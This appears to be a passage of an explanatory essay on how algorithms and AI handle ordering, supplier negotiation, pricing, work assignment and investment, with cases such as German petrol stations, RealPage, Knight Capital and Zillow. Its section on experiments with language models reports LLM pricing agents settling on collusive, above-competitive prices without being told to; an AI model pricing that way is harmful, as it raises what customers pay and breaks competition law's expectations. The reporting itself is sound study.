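Long and colleagues call the growth of these differences up the chain and over time *agent bullwhip*. It appeared even when customers bought exactly four units every week. The researchers tried asking the models for 10 and for 100 answers per order and taking the most common one, which should have helped if the only cause were random variation in the answers. The variation remained. Their explanation is that the models lack a stable ordering policy and make systematic mistakes, such as overreacting to unfilled orders or ignoring goods in transit, which they would often repeat when asked again.

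Hard limits worked better. A rule that no agent could spend more than its budget, which helped mainly by stopping panic orders, cut costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini, 41% for Llama 4 Maverick and only 3% for Qwen-3 4B. Costs also fell for every model when the agents were told what customers had bought that week, but the more advanced models did worse when given a five-week history and an analysis as well than when given that week's figure alone.

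The most effective remedy was reinforcement learning in simulated supply chains, which produced the last row of the table. All four roles trained one shared model and pooled what they learned about costs. When each role instead trained a separate model using only its own costs, extreme orders persisted. In real supply chains, the four roles often belong to different companies, which may not want to share their costs.

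The comparison with students is also a weak test. Using experienced managers instead would probably make little difference, since Long and colleagues cite research in which they did about as well as students in this game. But a firm can also automate its orders with a formula or a specialised model, and language models look weaker against those. In *gym-invmgmt* (2026), a benchmark for inventory methods, language models that chose each order directly were "still brittle". A language model that only adjusted the settings of an ordering policy from time to time was stable, but slower and weaker than the best optimisation methods, rules of thumb and trained networks.

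Having language models write the ordering rules may be more promising. In *Automated Design of Inventory Policy with Large Language Models* (2026), a language model proposes formulas for turning stock levels into orders, and an ordinary optimisation program finds the best numbers for each formula. The language model then uses the results to propose better formulas. Once the firm picks a formula, the same stock position always leads to the same order, so the run-to-run variation of the beer game disappears. A person can also read the formula before the firm uses it and check, for example, whether it counts goods in transit.

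### Negotiating with suppliers

Some retailers have also begun to automate part of the bargaining over prices and terms, though the evidence here is much thinner. Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants’ jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) reports that Walmart uses a negotiation agent from Pactum and has used Pactum's bots to extend payment terms across thousands of suppliers, citing Pactum's own website for both claims. The article does not report how many suppliers agreed, what Walmart gained or what suppliers received in return.

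Longer payment terms also differ from a better stock forecast because the buyer gains largely at the supplier's expense. If a retailer buys goods worth 100,000 a month from a supplier and pays 30 days later than before, it in effect gets a permanent interest-free loan of 100,000. The supplier may later raise prices to recover the cost. A fair test of a negotiation agent would therefore have to track prices and supply for some time after the deal and compare the results with those of human buyers who dealt with similar suppliers.

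The article gives more detail on Duvo.ai, a smaller company whose software negotiates with suppliers on behalf of retailers. The software estimates what a product should cost from the prices of raw materials, labour, transport and packaging, plus an acceptable margin for the supplier, and then accepts or rejects the supplier's price. If a supplier gets angry or turns down too many offers, the software passes the case to a person. The company's chief executive says that retailers don't have enough people to spend an hour researching each product, but that one can't expect the process to be fully autonomous.

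This is management by exception, with the supplier's reaction prompting human review. It should catch deals in which the software demands too much, but a supplier who has secured too high a price has no reason to complain. To find that kind of mistake, the retailer would need another check, such as a regular review of accepted prices.

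## How do algorithms set prices and direct daily work?

Like an ordering system, a pricing algorithm forecasts what customers will do, then picks the action with the best expected result. But a price also changes what customers do, and rivals can see it and respond. Software that directs daily work, such as delivery routes and shifts, differs from an ordering system because it usually sends people instructions without a manager approving each one first.

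### From demand to price

Suppose a shop buys a product for 6 and is considering three prices. The software uses past sales to estimate how many units the shop would sell in a week at each price.

| Price | Margin per unit | Expected sales | Expected weekly margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 100 | 300 |
| 10 | 4 | 85 | 340 |
| 11 | 5 | 60 | 300 |

The software proposes a price of 10, but the firm's own rules can change it. If the shop promises never to charge more than its main rival, and the rival charges 9.50, the software has to propose 9, which lowers the expected margin by 40 a week.

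Estimating sales is the hard part, because a shop rarely tries every price under the same conditions. If it has only charged 11 in December, when Christmas shoppers bought 80 units a week, the software may predict sales of 80 at that price all year. It would then propose 11 for an expected weekly margin of 400, but in an ordinary week the shop would earn only 300. Engineers can add the season to the model, or vary prices at random for a while to measure how sales respond, but the shop earns less at every price that turns out to be wrong.

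A simpler kind of program sets prices using only competitors' prices, without considering customers. Its rule might be "charge 1% less than the cheapest rival, but never less than 7". Two shops with this rule will push each other down to 7. Other combinations of rules push prices up. Suppose one shop always charges 1% less than its rival, while the rival, which has a better reputation, always charges 5% more than the first shop. Each rule probably looked reasonable to the person who approved it, but together they multiply both prices by about 1.04 (0.99 × 1.05) each round, so prices double in 18 rounds, even if customers have stopped buying.

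A program can also learn to copy the firm's own salespeople, which requires no estimate of demand at all.

### Copying the salesperson

Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2024), in *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, built such programs for an American metals retailer that sells mainly aluminium to local industrial firms. The retailer has thousands of products and no price list, so its 17 salespeople set the price of every line in every order. For each salesperson, the researchers fitted a formula to 16 months of that person's prices:

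log(m / (1 − m)) = the client's usual level + weights × features of the order

Here m is the margin, the share of the price left after paying for the metal. The features include the order's weight, the cost and market price of the metal, and how often the client buys. The formula reflects only what the salesperson charged, not whether the client accepted.

A copy can do better than the salesperson it imitates because it is consistent. People price similar orders differently from one day to the next. These salespeople, for example, tended to lower their margins after a day when many clients had accepted their quotes. But the copy also reproduces any mistake the salesperson makes consistently. If she has always undercharged small clients, the program will too. A model of demand might correct such mistakes, but it would need strong assumptions about how clients and competitors behave, and the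 salespeople might have been less willing to work with it.

The field experiment lasted eight business days and covered 2,075 quotes with 4,142 order lines. The salesperson first entered her own prices. For a randomly chosen 58% of quotes, the system then emailed her the prices from her own model, which she could accept, edit or ignore. For the rest, it emailed her only the prices she had just entered, so she had a reason to look again in both cases. Average gross profit per line was $105.11 when she saw the model's prices and $94.16 when she didn't, which Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer report as an 11% gain. The gain came from clients accepting more often, on 50% of lines instead of 43%.

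This effect is surprisingly large, given how little the salespeople used the model. They moved their price towards the model's on 19% of lines when they could see it, and on 14% when they couldn't. Clients also accepted more of the lines on which salespeople kept their own price, 52% in the group with recommendations against 45% in the group without. The recommendations can't have made those lines cheaper. A better price elsewhere in the same quote may have helped, and the recommendations may have influenced which prices the salespeople kept, but I would not rule out chance differences between the quotes in the two groups.

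 The difference in profit was statistically significant, but not by a wide margin (p = 0.033).

The researchers' simulations don't support their suggestion that, because the salespeople mostly kept their own prices, the 11% may understate what automation could achieve. If the models had set every price, expected profit would have been 4.9% higher than with the salespeople's prices. The best result, 7.8%, came from adding a second program that predicted whether the salesperson or her model would earn more on each quote. It tended to leave complex orders, such as those with many items or special processing, to the salesperson. This is management by exception, with cases sent to a person based on an estimate of where she adds value.

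### Routes, shifts and tasks

A van driver with ten stops can visit them in more than 3.6 million different orders. Routing software typically starts with a reasonable route, tries swapping stops and keeps the swaps that shorten the trip, as long as the driver meets the promised delivery times. Shift-scheduling software starts with a forecast of demand. If a shop expects 120 customers an hour and a cashier can serve 30, it needs at least four cashiers. The software then looks for the cheapest set of shifts that covers every hour and respects contracts, rest periods and holidays.

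Task assignment matches people to jobs. Suppose Ana needs two hours for job A and three for job B, while Ben needs three hours for A and six for B. If Ana does A, her faster job, and Ben does B, they work eight hours in total. If they swap jobs, they work only six. A supervisor who saw only that Ana was assigned job B might well override the assignment, since she is faster at A than at B.

An instruction like this makes sense only as part of the whole plan, which is one reason not to have managers approve instructions one at a time. Another is speed, because late vans and urgent orders can change the plan many times a day. So the software often instructs workers directly, and the manager hears only about exceptions, such as a driver who hasn't turned up.

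People still approve the settings. If the routing software allows two minutes for each stop but a stop takes three, a driver with 120 stops will finish two hours late every day, even though no manager decided to lengthen her shift. Her supervisor can excuse a late delivery, but the person who chose the two-minute setting has more authority over her day.

### Two experiments with assigned work

Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, tested how people respond to instructions from software. In an Alibaba warehouse, workers collect products from the shelves using lists of about 20 items. The same algorithm assigned all the lists in the experiment, but for 15 days half of the workers got theirs by scanning a barcode and the other half got theirs from a person who appeared to be assigning the work.

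In an experiment with only 50 workers, those who thought a machine was assigning their work rated the process as fairer, by about one standard deviation, and worked 16% to 18% more efficiently. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap*, the gain was largest among the workers who cared most about fairness, which suggests that suspicion of favouritism had been slowing people down. A second experiment with different workers gave similar results.

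Both groups had the same rule, so the experiment did not test whether algorithms assign work better than people do. It also suggests a risk that workers would trust a biased rule just as readily if it reached them through a scanner.

*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports an experiment comparing the quality of case assignments made by an algorithm and by managers at Peru's environmental enforcement agency. The agency had a backlog of legal cases against firms, each with a strict deadline. It built an algorithm that filled each analyst's list using the analyst's capacity and the expected time for each stage of a case, both of which the agency had set. The algorithm produced many possible allocations, and the agency chose the one with the highest projected output. Some analysts, selected at random, received these lists, while others received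 cases from their managers as before.

Analysts with the managers' lists finished about 40% of their cases on time. The share was about 5 percentage points lower for analysts with the algorithm's lists, with no detectable difference in fines or appeals. The managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts, but the algorithm did not match complexity to experience. It could hardly do so because the agency ran it before hiring 34 of the 104 analysts who were to receive cases.

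The system also showed suggested completion dates on randomly selected cases. The dates raised on-time completion by about 4 points, mainly where managers had chosen who got the case. The software was therefore more useful for organising the work than for choosing who should do it, at least in this agency. Managers had no say in the algorithm's lists, and a system that let them swap a few cases might have done better than either method.

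The results of the two experiments are compatible. Lists of 20 warehouse items are much alike, so an algorithm can assign them with little loss even without data on each worker's strengths. Legal cases and the people who handle them vary far more, and much of what the managers knew about their analysts was not in any database.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Setting prices by algorithm becomes a different problem when competitors do it too. The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, which must by law report every price change immediately. Pricing software became widely available to them in 2017.

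Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, found that petrol stations' margins rose after they adopted pricing software, but only if they had local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it. In an article with the same title, two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), put the increase at about 15% for adopting stations overall and almost 40% in the small markets where every station adopted. Petrol margins are thin, so even a large percentage increase can amount to a few cents a litre. In a 2021 version of the study, Assad and colleagues put the rise in two-station markets at 3.2 cents a litre, or €1.60 on a 50-litre tank.

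The likely explanation is that fast software removes the reward for cutting prices. Suppose two stations each sell 1,000 litres a day at a margin of 10 cents a litre, so each earns €100 a day. One then cuts its price by 2 cents and takes all of its rival's customers. If the rival takes a day to match the cut, the first station earns €160 that day, and each earns €80 a day afterwards. But if the rival's software matches the cut within minutes, the first station's daily earnings fall almost immediately from €100 to €80, and it soon learns not to cut prices.

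The stations' behaviour fits this account. In markets where both stations had adopted the software, each became more likely to match the other's price cuts immediately, but no more likely to follow its increases. Margins began to rise only about a year after both had adopted, possibly because the programs needed that long to learn that undercutting is unprofitable.

The main weakness is that the researchers couldn't see which stations had bought the software. They inferred it from sudden changes in pricing behaviour, such as more price changes a day and faster reactions to rivals. In their final analysis, they counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four such measures changed within four weeks, and about a fifth of stations qualified. Fast reactions helped to identify adopters, so adopters would be expected to react fast. But margins were not one of the measures, so the definition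 can't explain the rise in margins.

Stations that adopt may also differ from those that don't, for example by having better managers. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, assuming that headquarters had encouraged adoption. They found no direct evidence that any brand or software company had broken the law.

### Experiments with language models

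The software in Germany needed time and data to learn, but language models may reach high prices much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of language-model agents set prices in a simulated market over many rounds. They instructed each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit, and did not mention cooperating with the competitor or punishing it. The agents could see each other's past prices but not exchange messages, and they quickly settled on prices well above the competitive level. An August 2026 version of the paper reports the same pattern with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

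Small changes in the instructions had a large effect on prices and profits. Agents reminded to focus on long-run profit earned close to monopoly profits. Agents told instead that a lower price could increase sales set lower prices, though still above the competitive level. The first instruction also led agents to write more about avoiding price wars. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices.

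Pricing algorithms can also drive prices down. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a harsher market in which customers buy only from the cheapest seller. Most conventional learning programs ended up pricing close to cost. Language models kept prices high when they chose a price every round after reading the full history of both sellers' prices. But when they instead read a summary of results and updated their pricing plan only every 25 rounds, competition between two such agents pushed prices down towards cost.

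A manager might treat the update interval or the format of the sales history as a technical detail and choose the cheaper option without thinking about competition. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor has to look at the whole set-up, since the same model can produce either outcome. They also mention that software vendors now offer designs in which an agent prepares price changes for a person to approve, but neither experiment included such a person.

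### The RealPage case

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In late 2022 and early 2023, renters filed lawsuits against the company and about 50 of the largest American apartment owners and operators, as Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The renters alleged that the software enabled landlords to collude to raise rents. The US Justice Department brought its own case.

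While the petrol stations react to public prices, competing landlords allegedly gave RealPage confidential data, which its software then used to recommend rents to all of them. Clark and Ershov describe this kind of arrangement as *hub-and-spoke*: a shared supplier connects the firms, so they need never contact each other. The arrangement matters more when many local competitors use the same supplier. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of the one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*.

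In May 2026 a federal judge in North Carolina approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage must stop using landlords' confidential data to help set rents, but does not admit wrongdoing. The government told the court that the settlement fully resolved its concerns, though a group that favours tougher enforcement disagreed (Perlman, 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*). In October a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million for renters.

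The settlements do not establish whether the software raised rents, or by how much. Defendants may settle because they expect to lose or because a trial would cost more, so the $360 million is weak evidence on either question.

### How sensible approvals can raise prices

This can happen even if managers never approve a bad proposal. The shop that was choosing between 10 and 11 sells 60 units if it alone charges 11. If its rival's software follows the increase, it might sell 78, because customers can no longer go somewhere cheaper. Software trained on weeks when both shops raised their prices will predict 78 sales and a margin of 390 at 11, compared with 340 at 10, and will propose 11.

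A manager reviews a price increase proposed by her firm's pricing program. She checks the cost, sees that the forecast matches past sales, and approves it. A rival's manager approves a similar proposal for similar reasons. The two haven't spoken, and each has served her own firm well, but every customer now pays 10% more. Checking each proposal more carefully wouldn't help, because the increase comes from how the two programs respond to each other, which neither manager can see on her screen.

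Firms that use pricing software can reply that it only tracks demand. Rents rise when housing is scarce, and software may respond sooner than a person would. It should also cut prices sooner when demand is weak. This is a serious argument, because a price rise after a firm adopts software does not by itself show that competition has weakened.

Better demand forecasting doesn't explain the pattern in petrol. A station with no local competitor should benefit from better forecasts at least as much as any other station, but in the German study these stations' margins didn't rise significantly and their highest prices fell. Margins also didn't rise when only one of two stations adopted the software. A comparable test for rents would check whether the software raised rents more in buildings whose neighbours also used it.

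The shop example also shows a weakness in the defence. The estimate of 78 sales is correct, so the software is tracking demand, but demand at that price is high only because the rival raises its price too.

Restricting data is not a simple remedy either. A ban on sharing confidential data would not have affected the German stations, which used public prices. *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2025) examines another petrol market, where an antitrust settlement cut one firm off from detailed data on its rivals' prices while the others kept theirs. Competition then weakened. A firm that can't follow its rivals' prices closely is in effect committed to its own prices, and its rivals can use that to keep theirs high.

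Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators could instead test pricing programs in simulated markets before firms use them, and flag any that respond to a rival's price cut in ways that keep prices high. A firm could run the same test before approving a program, but the test would need to include its competitors' programs, and the firm usually won't know what those are.

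## How do algorithms choose investments?

Investors and firms use algorithms in three different ways. At some funds, software forecasts returns, sets how much of each asset to hold and sends the orders. Other investors, such as venture capital firms, use models to screen thousands of companies and then have people choose among those that pass. Ordinary firms can also use models to plan their own capital spending, such as a new warehouse. There is little public evidence on this last use, and one of the few well-documented cases is the failed home-buying business of the property website Zillow.

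### From a signal to a trade

A fund that trades by model starts with a *signal*, a measurement that has tended to come before high or low returns. Suppose shares in an industry usually return 4 percentage points a year more than a safe deposit, but have returned 6 points more in years after the industry's companies reported unexpectedly good profits. The profit reports are the signal, and after good ones the model raises its *expected excess return* from 4% to 6%.

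The next step is to decide how much to buy. A standard textbook rule is

weight = expected excess return / (risk aversion × variance).

The weight is the share of the portfolio that goes into the asset. Volatility is the standard deviation of yearly returns, and variance is its square. Risk aversion is a number the investor chooses, and a higher one means smaller positions. With an expected excess return of 4%, volatility of 20% and risk aversion of 2, the weight is 0.04 / (2 × 0.2²), or 50%. If the expected excess return rises to 6%, the weight rises to 75%.

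The rule comes from maximising the expected return minus a penalty for risk:

weight × expected excess return − ½ × risk aversion × weight² × variance.

Each dollar moved into the asset adds the same expected return, but the risk penalty grows with the square of the asset's weight, so each dollar adds a larger penalty than the one before. The rule gives the weight at which the penalty added by another dollar would cancel out its expected return.

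In a $100 million portfolio, the good profit reports therefore lead to a proposal to buy another $25 million of shares. An investment committee can check the arithmetic and ask whether the signal makes sense, but it can hardly check the forecast. With annual volatility of 20%, even a 100-year average return has a standard error of 2 percentage points, equal to the difference between the two forecasts. A committee that understands this has little reason to prefer its own number, so the model gets much of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority.

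Accepting a forecast that is too high can be expensive. If the model predicts 6% and the true figure is 3%, a 75% weight in shares leaves the investor no better off than holding none, because the penalty for risk cancels the entire expected return.

Forecasts matter even more when a fund chooses between similar assets. Suppose two groups of shares each have an expected excess return of 4% and volatility of 20%, and their returns have a correlation of 0.9. The version of the rule for several assets gives each group a weight of 26%. If the forecast for one group rises to 6%, its weight jumps to 158% and the other's falls to −92%, which means the fund borrows shares in the second group and sells them, hoping they do worse. Few committees would approve that, so funds usually cap their positions, which also limits the influence of the forecast. In the earlier example with a single risky asset,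 a 50% cap would have prevented any trade when the forecast rose from 4% to 6%.

The committee's main influence is over settings like these. Raising risk aversion from 2 to 4 halves every position the rule proposes, much as the supermarket's 95% target affected every order of olive oil.

The last step is execution. An order to buy $25 million of shares at once could push up the price, so software splits this "parent" order into many small "child" orders, which it places over time and across exchanges without a person approving each one.

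### How good are the forecasts?

Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, trained an "AI analyst" on company disclosures, industry trends and macroeconomic indicators. It predicted stock returns better than most professional stock analysts. The model had the advantage where information was clear but there was a lot of it, while the analysts did better where institutional knowledge was crucial, for example when a company was in financial distress or relied on intangible assets. This makes sense, since a distressed company's survival may depend on what its bank will accept, and its published accounts may contain little about that.

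Analysts and the machine together did better than the machine alone and made far fewer extreme errors. Avoiding extreme errors matters a lot under the sizing rule, because the cost of a wrong forecast grows with the square of the error. In the example above, a forecast that is 2 points too high costs the investor the equivalent of 0.25% of the portfolio a year, while a forecast 10 points too high costs 6.25%.

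IR Impact's *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (2023), a summary by the researchers, reports that analysts also improved relative to the AI model after "alternative data" became available on the companies they covered. Such data come from outside a company's own reports, such as records of card payments. The improvement was mainly at brokerages that had been hiring people with AI skills. Those brokerages may also have had bigger budgets or better training, so the hiring may not explain all of the improvement.

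These results are encouraging for people who work with models, but they don't show that human approval adds value. Merging two forecasts is different from letting a committee see the machine's forecast and decide when to overrule it, because the committee would have to recognise the cases in which people have the advantage. Predicting returns better than most analysts also doesn't guarantee a profit, because share prices may already reflect what the model has found, and trading costs money. Maryland Smith (2024), a business school's article about the study, extends the lesson to many other jobs. That is a big step from stock forecasting, where anyone can compare a prediction with the actual return.

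Training data can also distort tests of language models as investors. If a model's training text runs to 2025, it may include how a company's shares did in 2023, so a test on 2023 partly measures the model's memory. Researchers can avoid this by using only returns from after the training data end, but that leaves a short record. If a portfolio has volatility of 20%, one year's return can easily be 20 points above or below its long-run average by chance, so a language model that beats the market by 10 points in a year may have been lucky.

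### Screening companies

A venture capital firm cannot study every start-up, so a model can choose which ones its staff look at, while people still make every investment decision. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 start-ups will become great successes, and the model selects 500 for the staff to study, including 40 of the 100. The success rate in the selected group is 8%, against 1% overall, so the model saves the staff a great deal of work.

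But 60 of the 100 successes never reach the staff. The staff can reject any company the model proposes, but they can't override an omission they don't know about. Zheng and colleagues attribute this kind of influence to whoever selects the alternatives. These omissions are also hard to check, because 100 randomly chosen companies that the model had rejected would include, on average, fewer than one future success, and the staff might have to wait years to learn whether any had succeeded.

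The data can make the problem worse, because a model is trained on past outcomes, which depend partly on who received money. If investors used to ignore a certain kind of founder, many of those founders' companies will have failed for lack of funding. The model may then rate such companies as bad investments, and the firm's staff will see even fewer of them. A firm could break this cycle by regularly backing a few companies that the model had rejected, but it would be risking money to gain information.

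### Knight Capital, 2012

The failure at Knight Capital, a large American broker, occurred in the execution of customers' orders and did not involve a wrong forecast. The fullest public account is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. Its system for splitting parent orders into child orders ran on eight servers. In July 2012 the firm installed new code to let customers take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. It also reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on.

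One technician forgot to copy the new code to the eighth server. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded so that it would stop when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked properly. Orders that reached the eighth turned on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete because its counter was missing. The system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million.

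Despite the machine's speed, people had time to act before the market opened at 9:30, and they did intervene afterwards. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they came in.

After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that temporarily held unmatched trades. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop any orders. The screen that staff used to monitor risk fell behind when trading was heavy and didn't show the limits, so staff had to know them by heart. Because the account held positions from several sources, they couldn't quickly tell where the shares were coming from.

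The technology team tried to fix the system while it was still trading. They understandably suspected the new code, since the trouble had started the day it went live, and removed it from the seven servers where it was working. This made things much worse, because those servers also still contained Power Peg and now began to run it. The team had no rule about when to disconnect the system and investigate afterwards.

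An automatic limit would have been far more useful than a better-informed person. If Knight's unwanted positions had grown at a constant rate, they would have passed $2 million in under a second. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies. It also had a warning in October 2011, when another part of the business accidentally traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not check broadly whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

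The SEC fined Knight $12 million under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their access to the markets. According to the SEC (2013), the settlement was its first enforcement action under that rule.

### When ordinary firms invest

A firm deciding whether to build a warehouse or buy a machine typically forecasts what it will earn or save, discounts the later years and compares the total with the cost. Suppose a sorting machine costs $10 million and would save $1.5 million a year for ten years. At a discount rate of 8%, the savings are worth $10.07 million today, so the machine is just worth buying. If the forecast is $1.4 million a year, the savings are worth only $9.39 million and the firm should not buy. Lowering the forecast by 7% therefore reverses the decision, even if the board follows the same approval procedure.

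It is hard to find out how often a model produces that forecast, or how accurate such forecasts are. A firm makes few large investments compared with its stock orders, and it may not learn for years whether one was a mistake. It also has no obvious reason to publish the proposals it rejected. The next section covers how executives react when an AI recommends an investment.

Zillow is a useful exception because its algorithm helped price thousands of similar investments, the firm's shares traded publicly, and investors later sued. In 2018 Zillow began buying homes directly from owners, renovating them and reselling them. To make a quick offer, it had to predict what a home would sell for several months later.

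On the Zillow Group (2021) earnings call of 2 November 2021, the chief executive, Rich Barton, announced that the firm would close its home-buying business. He explained that it had needed accurate forecasts of home prices three to six months ahead and had aimed to stay within 2% of breaking even on each home. It made 5.76% in the second quarter of 2021 and expected to lose 5% to 7% in the fourth. On a $400,000 home, that is a gain of about $23,000 followed by a loss of $20,000 to $28,000.

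Zillow wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million for the third quarter and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth (Zillow Group, 2021). It planned to cut about a quarter of its workforce. It had bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021).

### What went wrong at Zillow?

Barton blamed the difficulty of forecasting. In three and a half years, the business had been through a pandemic, a temporary freeze in the housing market and an unprecedented rise in prices. He said it would be naive to assume such events would not happen again. Zillow had also bought homes faster than it could renovate and resell them, which exposed it to price changes for longer.

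*Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022), a federal ruling from the Western District of Washington that let most of a shareholder lawsuit proceed, summarises the shareholders' differing account. They allege that Zillow's algorithm originally proposed a price, which a pricing expert then adjusted. By early 2021 the firm was missing its targets for buying homes, partly because its models underestimated how fast prices were rising. It responded with "Project Ketchup", which added systematic increases to offers already set by the algorithm and the analysts. The increases averaged 4% to 8% between about June and August.

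According to the Western District of Washington's account in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024), purchasing managers raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%, and purchases more than doubled in one quarter. Zillow also allegedly reduced renovation work and paid contractors less for it. Many contractors then took on less work from Zillow or refused it, which added to the backlog of unsold homes.

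If this is right, people did override the algorithm, and their overrides contributed to the loss. The fall from a gain of 5.76% to an expected loss of about 6% is nearly 12 percentage points, and a 4% to 8% increase in the purchase price could account for a third to two-thirds of it. This estimate is rough, since renovation and holding costs also changed, and the managers may have been correcting offers that were too low.

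Zillow takes roughly that last view. Zillow Group's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, describes the complaint as being about manual adjustments made to improve the algorithms' accuracy. That is a reasonable defence of the first increases, because the models had underestimated the rise in prices. It is less convincing for increases made to reach a purchasing target, because an offer can be too low to attract enough sellers and still be a correct estimate of what the home is worth.

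No court has decided which account is true. The 2022 decision had to treat the allegations as true provisionally, and the later rulings were about whether shareholders could sue as a group. The Ninth Circuit's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2025) left the group action in place. On 5 October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review that ruling, according to *Zillow Group, Inc. v. Jaeger* (2026), a notice from WLF, a legal group that had supported Zillow's petition.

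An algorithm that values homes correctly on average can still lose money, because sellers choose which offers to accept. Suppose 100 identical homes are each worth $400,000. The algorithm offers $380,000 for half of them and $420,000 for the other half, so its average error is zero. If owners accept only offers of at least $400,000, the firm buys 50 homes and overpays by $20,000 on each. Barton said that only about 10% of serious sellers who asked Zillow for an offer sold to it, so the homes it bought were far from a random sample. Raising every offer would make this worse, because the firm would buy more of the homes that the algorithm had already overvalued.

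A competitor's experience also makes the loss look less inevitable. Redfin, which also bought homes, began lowering its offers in March 2021 because it expected price growth to slow. From June, it based its offers on the assumption that homes would lose value before it could list them. According to RealTrends (2021), Redfin's chief executive told investors that sales closed in the third quarter averaged 101.1% of the forecast price. Redfin had good reason to present itself well that week, but it faced the same housing market and made the opposite choice.

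People at Zillow had months to intervene, unlike those at Knight, and in October 2021 the firm stopped making new purchases for the rest of the year. By then it had already signed contracts to buy more homes, and those contracts accounted for most of the extra losses it expected in the fourth quarter. The additional time was of limited use because the firm committed to each purchase long before it could see whether the price had been right.

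Knight needed an automatic stop and a second person to check the installation. At Zillow, checking each offer more carefully would have done little if senior managers had told staff to buy more homes. Letting someone who was not responsible for the purchasing target veto the price increases would have been more useful, as would limiting how many homes the firm could own before it had resold enough to test its forecasts.

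### When many investors use similar models

If many investors use similar models, they may all buy or sell at the same time, even if none of them has made a mistake. This can happen under the sizing rule. Suppose funds with a total of $100 billion follow the rule with an expected excess return of 4%, volatility of 20% and risk aversion of 2. The rule gives shares a weight of 50%, so the funds hold $50 billion of them. If volatility rises to 30%, the weight falls to 22%, and the funds need to sell about $28 billion of shares.

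Those sales can push prices down and make them more volatile, so the rule proposes more sales. Each fund's committee sees a sensible proposal to reduce risk in a turbulent market and approves it, as the managers in the pricing example approved their price increases. A committee that realised the others were selling too might well want to sell before they did.

Shared forecasts create a similar risk. If 100 funds make independent forecasting errors of about 2 percentage points, most of the errors cancel and the average forecast is wrong by about 0.2 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the funds buy the same data or build on the same language model, the average is wrong by about 1.4 points. Under the sizing rule, that shifts the average fund's position by about 18% of its portfolio instead of 2.5%. Adding more funds barely reduces this error, because the part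 they share doesn't cancel.

Knight's accident gives some idea of how far a mass of orders in one direction can move prices. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%. This is an extreme case, because one firm was trading blindly at enormous speed. Investors who sold together for a good reason would probably spread their orders over a longer time, and others might buy once prices had fallen far enough.

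People also copy each other. Models could make markets more varied if investors train them on different data for different purposes. Zillow and Redfin both used algorithms to price homes, yet they moved in opposite directions in 2021. If all large home buyers had relied on Zillow's forecasts and price increases, their purchases would have pushed up the recent sale prices that such models learn from, and the forecasts would have looked correct for a while.

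To judge the danger, a regulator would therefore need to know how similar investors' models are and how much money is invested using them. As with pricing programs, it could test the models together, giving them the same imaginary market shock and adding up the trades they propose. The regulator could also see from the total whether there would be enough buyers for all the proposed sales.

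## Can AI systems plan strategy or run a business?

Language models can write business plans that investors rate about as highly as those of successful applicants to a start-up programme. The best models now run a simulated vending machine at a good profit, but AI agents running real shops have done worse and needed a lot of human help. Tests of strategy rely mostly on investors' ratings or simulations, neither of which shows how a real firm would have fared.

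### Why strategy is harder to hand over

A supermarket orders olive oil every week and learns within a month or so whether it ordered too much. It might enter a new country once in ten years and wait another five to find out whether that was wise.

A firm makes so few big decisions that it can hardly tell whether an adviser is any good at them. Suppose a good adviser picks the better of two options 60% of the time, and a useless one 50% of the time. The firm would need to see about 150 decisions to have an 80% chance of telling them apart with a standard statistical test. At three big decisions a year, that would take 50 years. Alibaba's ordering system covers over 100,000 products, so it makes 150 decisions almost at once.

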